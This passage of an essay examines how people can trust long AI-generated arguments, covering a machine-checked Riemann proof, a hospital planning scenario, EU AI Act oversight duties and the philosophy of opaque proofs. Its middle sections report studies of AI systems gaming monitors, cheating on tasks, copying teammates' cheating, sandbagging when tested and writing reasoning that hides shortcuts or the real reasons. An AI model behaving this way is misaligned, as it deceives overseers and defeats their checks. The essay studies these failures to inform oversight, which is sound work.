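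Sernau's editions largely avoid this problem. They prove the same five statements and a machine has checked the result, so it doesn't matter whether their steps resemble Alpöge's. No machine has checked the accounts in ordinary mathematics, so where one of them relies on the Lean code for a step, someone has to find that step in the code and confirm that it makes the same claim under the same conditions.

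Naskręcki's atlas makes part of this comparison exact. For two of the links between components, it isolates a formal statement of the form "if this estimate holds, then the Riemann hypothesis follows", and Lean's kernel has accepted both. A reader can study the analytic half of the proof, take the precisely stated estimate as given, and know where her understanding stops. The atlas also maps 107 definitions and theorems to their place in the code, but only some of those have been checked separately.

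Descriptions that AI systems attach to code need more caution. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an explorable map of all 175,187 files, in which a classifier assigns each file to a field of mathematics. The classifier's label matches a language model's reading of the file about half the time. The map's notes include this figure and advice to treat the model's labels as a guide. A visitor who skips the notes could get a clear but partly wrong picture of what the proof contains.

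For decisions outside mathematics, a summary can mislead even when its recommendation is right. Suppose the full case for closing the bridge is 4,000 pages long and includes the fact that the 30 percent figure describes the worst wires, which its calculations take into account. A two-page summary leaves this out and gives 30 percent as the strength the cables have lost. The city correctly closes the bridge, but an official then uses the summary to work out whether a single ambulance could cross and gets the wrong answer, because the figure never applied to the whole cable.

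### Writing that hides the hard steps

An accurate rewriting can still fail to help its reader. Tao finds that AI systems write nearly flawless prose but often dwell on trivial points and rush past the most novel parts of an argument, or even obscure them. Alpöge gave an example from the enormous written version of his own proof, where the first theorem began with the statement that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

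Better training might fix that, and Tao expects AI exposition to improve a good deal. But he warns that it could also become "too slickly written", losing the traces of an author's struggles that show a reader where to slow down. He calls these traces natural friction, as opposed to the artificial friction of typos and disorganisation. A text with neither kind is easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes all over a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

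Kirchner's sneaky prover shows that an AI can be trained to write wrong solutions that a reviewer feels she has followed. This is a problem because she would naturally rely on that feeling when judging an argument. A better test is whether she can use the argument, for example by saying which step would fail if one assumption were dropped, or by adapting it to a new case. Within ten days of the release, the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems hold. This shows that the method can be adapted, but not that any person follows it.

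Tao describes a final stage in which mathematicians give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to neighbouring results and teach it in textbooks. He considers this stage the slowest and the one AI tools can speed up least. Sernau's five days are some evidence against him, at least on length. But a proof that is 200 times shorter may still be a compressed first proof, and whether it is the right one depends on whether mathematicians find its ideas useful elsewhere.

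### When there may be no short version

Some arguments may be impossible to rewrite in these ways because they consist of a great many unrelated cases. The 200-terabyte proof that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced in 2016 is about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². They asked whether the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on.

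The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers with a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first claim has a short justification, a list of 7,824 colours. A person could check it in about 20 working days by spending a minute on each of the roughly 9,500 triples. Justifying the second claim means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and his colleagues used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce this to just under a trillion cases, which would still take a person more than 30,000 years at one case a second, without sleep.

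A person can understand the plan of this proof in an afternoon, including why the cases cover every colouring, but she can't understand why 7,825 is the limit. There may be no explanation beyond the fact that every case fails, each for its own reasons. Someone may still find a general principle that makes the cases unnecessary. Mathematicians have looked for one for the four colour theorem for fifty years, but so far they have only shortened its list of patches.

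In any given formal system, some theorems have only long proofs. Suppose we could use a formula to calculate, from the length of a provable statement, the maximum length of its shortest proof. We could then find out whether a computer program ever stops by having a machine search every text up to that length for a proof that it does. If the program stops, a record of its run is a proof, so if the machine found no proof, the program would never stop. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So there is no such formula, and for any limit a formula sets, some provable statement needs a longer proof.

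The argument doesn't identify those statements, and they may not interest anyone. It also applies only to a fixed formal system. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously, so a proof that is far too long to follow today may become short once mathematicians accept a new principle.

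## What can a reviewer rely on when the reasons cannot be checked by machine?

A machine can check a proof that nobody understands, because each step follows exact rules. Most reasons for acting have no such rules. They combine facts with forecasts and judgments about how to weigh one person's interests against another's, so a reviewer who can't follow them needs other grounds for trust.

### A hospital's winter plan

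Imagine that an AI system advises a hospital to postpone 400 hip and knee replacements by six weeks each, and to use the staff and space for eight extra intensive-care beds in January and February. The supporting case runs to 3,000 pages, and the hospital's director has to decide by the end of November. The case includes these claims:

| Claim | Kind | How the director can examine it |
|---|---|---|
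| No nurse will work more hours than the law allows | Formal | Have a program check the rota |
| Every shift has enough qualified nurses | Formal, once someone defines "enough" and "qualified" | Settle the definitions, then run the program |
| Intensive care will need 30 beds in January | Testable | Compare the system's forecasts with past winters and with this one |
| The extra beds will prevent five deaths | Partly testable | Look at hospitals that have added beds |
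| Preventing five deaths justifies 400 delays | Judgment | Decide what matters more |
| The case leaves out nothing important | Judgment | Ask people who know the hospital |

Even the formal claims depend on somebody choosing the right definitions. But the director can reduce some of the judgments to simpler questions. Four hundred delays of six weeks add up to 2,400 weeks of waiting, often in pain, or 480 weeks for each of the five deaths the extra beds are estimated to prevent. She doesn't need to read 3,000 pages to form a view on whether preventing a death justifies that much waiting. However, she has no simple way to check the estimate of five, and if the beds would prevent only one death, the figure rises to 2,400 weeks.

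AI developers also rely on a mixture of tests and judgment when they decide whether to release a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outside organisations, and "holistic" assessments of harder questions, such as whether people could lose control of the model. The loss-of-control assessment comes with a list of key assumptions. Other people can repeat a test, but somebody has to judge whether the tests cover the right dangers and whether the assumptions hold.

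### Three hundred successes

The director might trust the system because it has been right before. Suppose the hospital has checked 300 of the system's past recommendations and all of them turned out well. By the same arithmetic as for spot checks, a system that fails 1 percent of the time would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. After n successes without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

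A run of 300 successes rules out a failure rate above 1 percent, and a single failure among those 300 cases would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 successes in a row. A hospital that redraws its winter plan once a year will never build up a useful record of winter plans, so the 300 successes have to come from other decisions.

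The rule assumes the new case is like the old ones, and the cases people can check tend to be the easy ones. If the system predicts when a patient can go home, the hospital learns within days whether it was right. But it may take years to learn whether postponing 400 operations was wise, and nobody will ever see what would have happened otherwise.

Rare cases are also easy to miss. If the system fails on every day with a major accident, and one day in a thousand has one, a random sample of 300 days has a 74 percent chance of including none. If 20 of the 300 recommendations came from epidemics, the clean record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent in epidemics. If the developer has since replaced the model, some or all of the record comes from a different system.

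The system may also behave differently when people are likely to check its work. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which an AI agent earns rewards for completing tasks and loses them when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking a rule gains ten points, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 50 points when it does, the agent gains five points per violation on average. Training can then favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles. An agent that can tell safety training from ordinary work can learn to respect the rules only in safety training. Baum reasons from incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens, but where it does, 300 successes in checked cases are no evidence about unchecked ones.

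Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. *Why do models task game* compares many models and finds that those that cheat more on long tasks also make up more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. The paper calls this weak evidence of a general tendency, because the two habits may share another cause, such as the developer's priorities.

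*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating on a low-stakes task is a useful warning, as the title suggests, because it shows that the model will cheat. Good behavior on such a task is less reassuring, since the model may simply have had little to gain from cheating.

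### When several AI systems agree

The director could show the plan to three AI systems from different companies. Suppose each gives the wrong verdict on 10 percent of plans. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one plan in a thousand, and a unanimous verdict will be wrong about 0.14 percent of the time.

But the systems may have learned from the same flawed medical study. If half of each system's errors come from sources that mislead all three, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 6 percent of the time, which is not much better than asking one system. With ten systems, it is wrong about 8 percent of the time. Adding systems makes unanimity less reliable because each added system may err on its own and break up a correct consensus, but it will repeat any error that all the systems share.

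Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

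Kim's team could count errors because the questions had known answers. On matters of judgment, people can often see only whether the systems agree. In Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, two AI judges marked how well models defended their answers to moral dilemmas. The judges agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defence had failed, but they would have agreed about 70 percent of the time by chance, because they found failures in only about 18 percent of cases. People settled the 352 disagreements, but this couldn't reveal mistakes that both judges had made.

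Systems that see each other's work are even less independent. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 on an experiment with AI agents that write code. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and got the work accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too. Among agents that saw only honest work, the figure was 4 percent. The director would therefore learn more by asking each system to make its own plan from the hospital's records than by asking it to approve the existing one. She could then look into the places where the plans differ, although plans that match may still share a mistake.

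### Testing what the plan predicts

A long argument usually implies something about the world that a reviewer can observe. The director can ask for predictions, write them down and check them later. A correct prediction should raise her confidence less if it was likely to come true anyway.

Suppose the director initially gives the system's account of winter illness a 50 percent chance of being right. The system predicts a busy intensive-care ward in the last week of November. A busy ward is 95 percent likely if the account is right, but also 90 percent likely if it is wrong, so seeing one should raise her confidence only to 51 percent. If the system instead predicts a sudden peak among patients under 40, which is 60 percent likely if the account is right and 10 percent likely if it is wrong, seeing that peak should raise her confidence to 86 percent. She should choose some of the predictions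 herself, because a system trained to win approval can offer ones that are almost sure to come true.

Wrong theories can also make good predictions. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well while believing that they went round the Earth. If the director uses the system's account only to predict what will happen under the same conditions, it may not matter whether the account is wrong. But it matters if she changes something, as the winter plan does, because a theory that fits the past can still be wrong about the effects of a change.

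The claim that the extra beds will prevent five deaths is especially hard to test because it compares this winter with one that will never happen. If about 100 patients die in intensive care in a normal winter, that number will often vary by ten through chance alone, so the director could learn almost nothing from a fall of five. A trial across many hospitals could measure the effect, but not by November. No observation can test whether preventing five deaths justifies 400 delays.

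An AI system may recognise that people are testing it, which a hospital ward can't do when people test a forecast about it. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a section on this possibility, headed "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The system says it recommends its plan because the plan would prevent five deaths. If it recommended the plan because earlier users approved of plans that added intensive-care beds, the director, relying on the stated reason, would be wrong about what the system is likely to recommend next year.

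Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can sometimes read it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether such reasoning is complete. The researchers put hints about the answer into questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but the method is still useful because it compares what a model writes with what changes its answer.

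Developers can make the problem worse by punishing what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, the model used 61 percent fewer words associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

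If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was a small run and was not used in any model Google released, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

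Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough, since rewards can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning, as Baum argues. A model may also misreport its work without planning to. *Why do models task game* notes that the written reasoning before a misleading summary often contains nothing more suspicious than "Let me summarize what I've done."

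Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote before a decision with the justification they gave afterwards, using 200 moral dilemmas without a clearly right answer. An AI judge sorted each argument by type, such as an appeal to consequences, to an established rule or to someone's need for help. Depending on the model, the justification used a different type of argument than the reasoning did in about 20 to 42 percent of dilemmas. Appeals to consequences were more common in the justifications (16 percent) than in the reasoning (8 percent). The models also defended their justifications slightly less well under questioning.

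The type of argument can change without dishonesty. A doctor may refuse to mislead a patient on principle, then tell a colleague that lies destroy trust, and believe both. Some of the mismatches may also come from the judge, since a single model did all the sorting. But a reader who saw only the justifications would think the models cared more about consequences, and less about values, than their reasoning suggests.

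Outsiders often can't make this comparison. Henselmans and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5.4's reasoning because OpenAI encrypts it, and they had only the companies' summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

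The director can run a version of Anthropic's test without reading any reasoning. She changes the estimate of deaths prevented from five to zero and asks for a new recommendation. If the system still recommends the extra beds, the estimate wasn't decisive. She can do the same with costs, staffing or the name of the equipment supplier. The test covers only the factors she thinks of changing, and it may fail if the system detects that it is being tested.

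### What an unsure reviewer can do

If the director has tried all this and is still unsure, she can refuse the plan, delay it, allow only steps she can reverse, or insist on a plan whose reasons somebody at the hospital can follow.

Refusing can do harm, even though it feels safe. Suppose a good plan would prevent five deaths and a bad one would cause eight, and she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this one is good. Accepting it would prevent 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 deaths on average. Refusing would be better only if the chance were below about 62 percent, but she may not know whether it is 80 percent or 50. Refusing also leaves the hospital's current plan in place, and perhaps nobody has examined the reasons for that one either.

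Delay makes sense if she expects evidence that could change her mind, such as two more weeks of admissions data to test the forecast. But a plan that starts halfway through winter may prevent only half as many deaths. If no new evidence is coming, she risks more deaths by waiting and learns nothing from it.

The hospital could take reversible steps, such as opening two of the eight beds, postponing 50 operations and looking at the results after two weeks. It would lose some of the benefit in the meantime and see only effects that appear quickly and on a small scale. For example, it may be able to staff two beds easily but not eight. Some steps are less reversible than they look, since patients can't get back the weeks they spent waiting and nurses who resign over the new rota may not return. After several small steps, the hospital may have reorganised so much around the plan that going back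 would be expensive.

Google took a limited first step of this kind with Gemini 4 Argon by initially giving the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). A company can withdraw access from a small group more easily than from the public, though it can't take back what the group has learned from the model. A trial with trusted users also provides little evidence about what attackers would do with the model.

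Finally, the director could accept only a plan whose reasoning someone at the hospital can follow. Perhaps the best such plan opens four beds and prevents three deaths instead of five. Two more people would die, but the hospital could explain its reasons to the patients whose operations it postpones, and its staff could notice when one of those reasons stops being true. The two additional deaths are another form of the legibility tax from Kirchner's experiment. The rule also rewards systems for producing reasons that people like, and people tend to rely too much on fluent explanations, even wrong ones.

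Small steps are probably the best of these choices when harm shows quickly and the hospital can stop it. They help much less when harm appears late, as with a drug whose side effects take ten years to develop. Refusing, or insisting on reasons that people can follow, is better in those cases, though the director should expect to turn down some good proposals as a result.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

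European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
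- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools and methods are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a July 2026 law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products. A hospital may therefore have to follow different dates for different systems, and some of its planning software may not count as high-risk.

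The opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The standard on human oversight was still being developed when Spain's AESIA published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) in December 2025.

Nothing on the list explicitly requires the overseer to follow the system's reasons for a particular recommendation. She has to understand what the system can and can't do, which she could learn partly from its track record and from tests. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) supports this reading, arguing that an overseer under Article 14 supervises a running system and can intervene, but doesn't have to take part in every decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, on decisions "based solely on automated processing", seems to call for a person to take part in the decision itself.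 That person might approve everything without thinking, and could then protect people less than a supervisor who knows when to step in.

In one case, the Act does require more than a result. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 bars users from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum work where the law treats it as disproportionate. The lawmakers could require this check because people can compare a face with a photograph. They set no such requirement for other high-risk systems, whose conclusions may be much harder to verify.

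The opposing argument is that the power to override is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) holds that a system must be transparent enough to give overseers something substantive to review, and adds that people have done poorly at overseeing algorithms. Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes a legal commentary by Fink that lists three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's understanding of the system, authority, and working environment. Fink also cautions about the limits of human oversight.

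Both sides are partly right, as the hospital director's case shows. She can have good grounds to override the plan without following its 3,000 pages. The forecast may have failed in November, the rota may break the law, or she may find the delays unacceptable. But if the mistake is deep in the argument and affects none of these, she has the legal power to stop the plan but no reason to use it. Article 14 probably permits this, because its requirements are "appropriate and proportionate" and concern the system more than each chain of reasoning. However, no court has yet had to apply them.

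AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, leave reviewers even less time for such judgments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires the form of oversight to vary from case to case while an agent is working, and that no existing system for enforcing rules on running agents can vary it in this way.

Regulators will also find it difficult to tell whether an overseer has the abilities the law requires. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, not just a person who is present, and argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that the director is allowed to press it. To find out whether she would press it at the right time, the hospital could mix deliberately bad plans in with the real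 ones and count how many of the bad ones she overrides. But this would only measure how well she catches mistakes the testers thought of, in plans they understood well enough to alter.

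## Does a reviewer who cannot follow the reasons know that the conclusion is true?

The hospital director can have good grounds for accepting the winter plan without following its 3,000 pages. It is less clear whether she then knows the plan is good or has only made a sensible bet. Philosophers have traditionally taken knowledge to be true belief that the believer has good reason to hold. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, point out that this definition seems to exclude most of what people learn from experts. A patient who can't judge the reasons for his doctor's diagnosis apparently has no good reason of his own to believe it.

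Philosophers have argued about machines in particular since 1979, mostly using examples from mathematics.

### Tymoczko's argument

People know something *a priori* if they can justify it by reasoning alone, as with 7 + 5 = 12. They know it *a posteriori*, or empirically, if their justification includes observation, as with the melting point of lead. Mathematical theorems are the standard example of a priori knowledge, and Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour theorem is an exception. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

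1. A traditional proof is an a priori deduction that convinces people, that someone could formalize, and that people can survey.
2. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof, because no one could go through the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept the result of those calculations because they have empirical evidence that the computer works.
4. So mathematicians know the four colour theorem only a posteriori.

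Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had to change what they mean by "proof". In his view, they also had to give up the beliefs that mathematics never uses experiments and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

Even if Tymoczko's argument works, it doesn't make the theorem an ordinary empirical fact. In 1970 Saul Kripke described someone who believes that a large number is prime because a computer has reported it. She relies partly on the laws of physics and on how the machine is built. But the number is necessarily prime, and someone else could prove that it's prime by reasoning alone. Tymoczko's argument is therefore about how people know the theorem.

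Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a whole proof at once and sometimes to mean going through it step by step. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler, who calls a proof locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps are enough. People can grasp why Appel and Haken's cases would settle the theorem, but they can't check all the cases by hand. Readers of the Riemann code could do neither when Alpöge released it, so the code is a harder case than the one Tymoczko had in mind.

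### Four replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a student can't follow a good mathematician's proof, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. The same is true if no mathematician can follow a computer's proof, provided that the computer used valid steps. People who doubt that it is correct are doubting whether it is a proof, and their doubt doesn't make it a new kind of proof.

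Teller seems right about the word "proof", but most of Tymoczko's point about knowledge still holds. A mathematician who believes the theorem still has to say why she thinks the steps are valid, and her answer will mention a computer.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the answer is empirical but denied that this was new, since they held that long calculations had always been partly empirical, whoever did them. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to believe that she made no slips and read her result correctly. She holds these beliefs about what happened on the paper because of experience.

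Appel recalled that the audience at a 1977 talk on the proof divided by age. People over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under forty couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were. Both groups were judging how reliable a process was, as Detlefsen and Luker would expect.

E. R. Swart compared Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem with other proofs by cases. For example, one can show that no square number ends in 7 by squaring only the digits 0 to 9, because the last digit of a number determines the last digit of its square. The ten squares end in 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1. Appel and Haken's proof has the same three parts: an argument that certain cases are enough, a list of the cases, and a check of each one. Swart held that if their proof doesn't explain why its theorem is true, then no proof by cases explains anything,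 because the number of cases affects only whether someone needs a computer.

In 1987 Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko, claiming that Appel and Haken had proved nothing and had only found an empirical solution to a problem about maps. Secco and Pereira answer that a description of what the computer did is also a set of instructions, which anyone could carry out by hand given enough lifetimes, and that doing so would be calculating, not experimenting. Two runs of an experiment may give different results and both be correct, because conditions may have changed, but if two runs of a calculation differ, at least one contains a mistake.

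Dag Prawitz's 2008 position seems the most convincing. He agrees with Tymoczko that anyone who relies on a computer for a theorem knows it only a posteriori, but he denies that this makes the theorem less certain, because a computer's report that it has found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. People know many things empirically with great confidence, such as that they have a liver. The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, which several independent checkers have accepted, is empirical for nearly everyone, and it is much stronger than the evidence for a typical theorem that two referees have read.

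### Relying on other people

Most expert knowledge has the same structure, as Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or assessed all the evidence for its result. He concluded that either each physicist can know the result without having most of the evidence, or only the group knows it.

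Hardwig didn't think the physicists should trust each other less. He argued that someone who tried to judge everything for herself would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". Experts usually know more than the people who rely on them.

He also held that she has no evidence for the expert's claim, only a good reason to think that the expert has some. This seems too strict. If a geologist with an excellent record says that a slope is about to collapse, her saying so is evidence that it is, even for people who know nothing about slopes. Their trust isn't blind, because although they can't judge her reasons, they can find out whether other geologists agree and whether she gains anything from a road closure.

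In the physics experiment, though, somebody understood each part. A physicist with a question about the detector could ask the person who built it. Alpöge has little mastery of some of the mathematics in his own proof, so for now only the AI system may be able to answer questions about those parts.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that a belief based on a computer proof can be a priori. He starts from the principle that people may accept what they understand someone to be telling them, unless they have a reason to doubt it. He reasons that intelligible statements normally come from rational sources, which normally get things right. A listener has to hear the statement, but her hearing it isn't a premise in her justification for believing it.

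Someone working through a long calculation also relies on her memory or notes for the first line by the time she reaches the last. If this reliance made her knowledge of the conclusion empirical, hardly any proof longer than a few lines would give a priori knowledge. Burge thinks that memory only preserves the earlier reasoning, and that another person or a computer can pass reasoning along in a similar way.

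Whether he is right makes little practical difference to a reviewer of AI systems. His principle does not apply when there is reason for doubt, and with AI systems there often is, because training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. The reviewer then needs empirical evidence that this particular system is reliable.

### Witness or instrument?

People trust witnesses and thermometers for different reasons, though both can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes what it calls the vulnerability problem, in which a listener who can't check a speaker's report depends on the speaker's sincerity as well as her reliability, even though speakers can lie. Sincerity doesn't apply to a thermometer, but its user needs to know how accurate it is and in what conditions it fails.

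A proof assistant's kernel is an instrument in this sense. It applies the same fixed rules to every proof and gains nothing if people believe the theorem. The AI system that wrote the proof is more like a witness. Training on human approval can shift its answers towards what people find convincing, and it may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a thermometer works the same way during calibration as afterwards. A reviewer can take these possibilities seriously without deciding whether an AI system can lie as a person can.

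In the Riemann case, people can use a program to check everything the AI system has offered, so they don't have to trust the system. The hospital director can use a program to check the nurses' hours in the rota, but for most of the plan she has only the system's claims and whatever she can find out about its record.

In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", and that AI is changing this. An astronomer can know that Saturn has rings without seeing them with the naked eye, but she needs to know something about her telescope, or she may mistake a scratch on the lens for a comet.

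Suppose the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most people who then believed the hypothesis would not have run the proof checker themselves. They would be relying on reports from people who had, just as most people who believe Saturn has rings rely on reports from people who have seen them through a telescope. Anyone with a large enough computer could run a checker herself instead of relying on those reports.

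### Opaque but reliable processes

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know every element of it that matters to whether she should believe the result. It is essentially opaque if she could never know them all, because of the kind of creature she is. A weather simulation with trillions of steps is essentially opaque to everyone. A process can be opaque without being secret. Alpöge published every line of the Riemann code, and it is still opaque to the people who download it.

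Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that a person can be justified in believing the result of an opaque process as long as the process is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. It builds on Alvin Goldman's more general theory of knowledge, which fits everyday cases well. For example, people knew what was in front of them before anyone understood how eyes work.

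Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable. Its developers can test whether the program calculates correctly and whether its output fits the world. Researchers can check whether different models give the same result. They can also look at the method's past successes and failures. Experts can judge whether the model makes sense.

But somebody has to gather this evidence, often with the help of other opaque processes. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes the resulting regress for mathematical proofs. People who can't read a proof trust the program that checked it. That program depends on a compiler, an operating system and a chip, none of which they have inspected either. In 1994 a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip made it get some divisions wrong, and Ken Thompson showed in a lecture that a corrupted compiler can sabotage a program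 whose code is faultless. Yu and Jia conclude that people can't escape the regress by fixing one known fault after another.

Nobody can inspect every layer, but people can test an instrument without inspecting it. Early users of the telescope could point it at a distant building, read the inscription, and then walk over to check their reading. Lean's users can test a kernel on proofs they have checked by hand and on faulty proofs it should reject. They can also run different checkers on different machines, so that a single bad chip can't affect all of them. Errors are still possible, as the kernel bug of July 2026 showed, but the regress only has to end in something people have good evidence for, even if they can still doubt it.

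A test of whether a process is reliable must not depend on that process's own output. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, a driver who has never tested her fuel gauge sees that it reads full. She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After doing this every day for a month, she decides that the gauge is reliable. A hospital would make the same mistake if it asked an AI system to score its own past recommendations and counted the high scores as successes.

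A reviewer must also decide which process's success rate matters. The winter plan came from an AI system, from a particular model, and from that model's forecasts of intensive-care admissions in a year with a new virus. All three descriptions are accurate, but the processes they describe may have different success rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is minor for a kernel, which checks every proof the same way, but serious for a system people use for many kinds of decision.

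Reliabilism answers the charge that opacity rules out knowledge. If the director's system is reliable about winter plans, then on this theory she can know that the plan is good. But she could have the same evidence about an unreliable system, and then she would not know this. A reliabilist can accept that result, because the theory allows people to know things without knowing that they know them. It is harder to accept for someone who has to justify her decision to a board, because the board will want evidence that the system is reliable.

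### Knowing that and understanding why

Suppose someone says that 131 × 137 is four million. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't need a calculator to reject this, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. A calculator would give the right answer, 17,947, but not that reason. His test of understanding is whether you can "make it fit in your brain" and work the result out again from the idea alone. People know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but by this test they mostly don't yet understand why.

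Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of mathematical understanding. According to Boston Review, one proposal is that a person understands a proof if she can reconstruct the plan behind it, and another is that she understands it if she has the abilities she needs to reason successfully. On either account, understanding takes more than a well-supported true belief.

William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. He believed that the controversy over the four colour theorem came from a desire to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

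In his August 2026 essay, Tao quotes Thurston and divides the work of solving a problem into five stages: someone produces a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it becomes part of the standard theory. He arrives at these stages by asking how people could meet a goal and still be dissatisfied. If the goal is only to solve as many problems as possible, they get a flood of wrong solutions. If they also require verification, they may get correct proofs that nobody understands.

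People can know that a theorem is true as early as the second stage, but most of the understanding comes later. AI systems and proof assistants have sped up the first two stages the most, so Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can write up, referee or absorb them.

*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) recalls a thought experiment from Yehuda Rav's 1999 essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* about what mathematics would lose if it had correct answers without proofs. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could answer any mathematical question, which logicians know to be impossible. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because proofs contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems, and people who only collected answers would soon run out of ideas for new questions.

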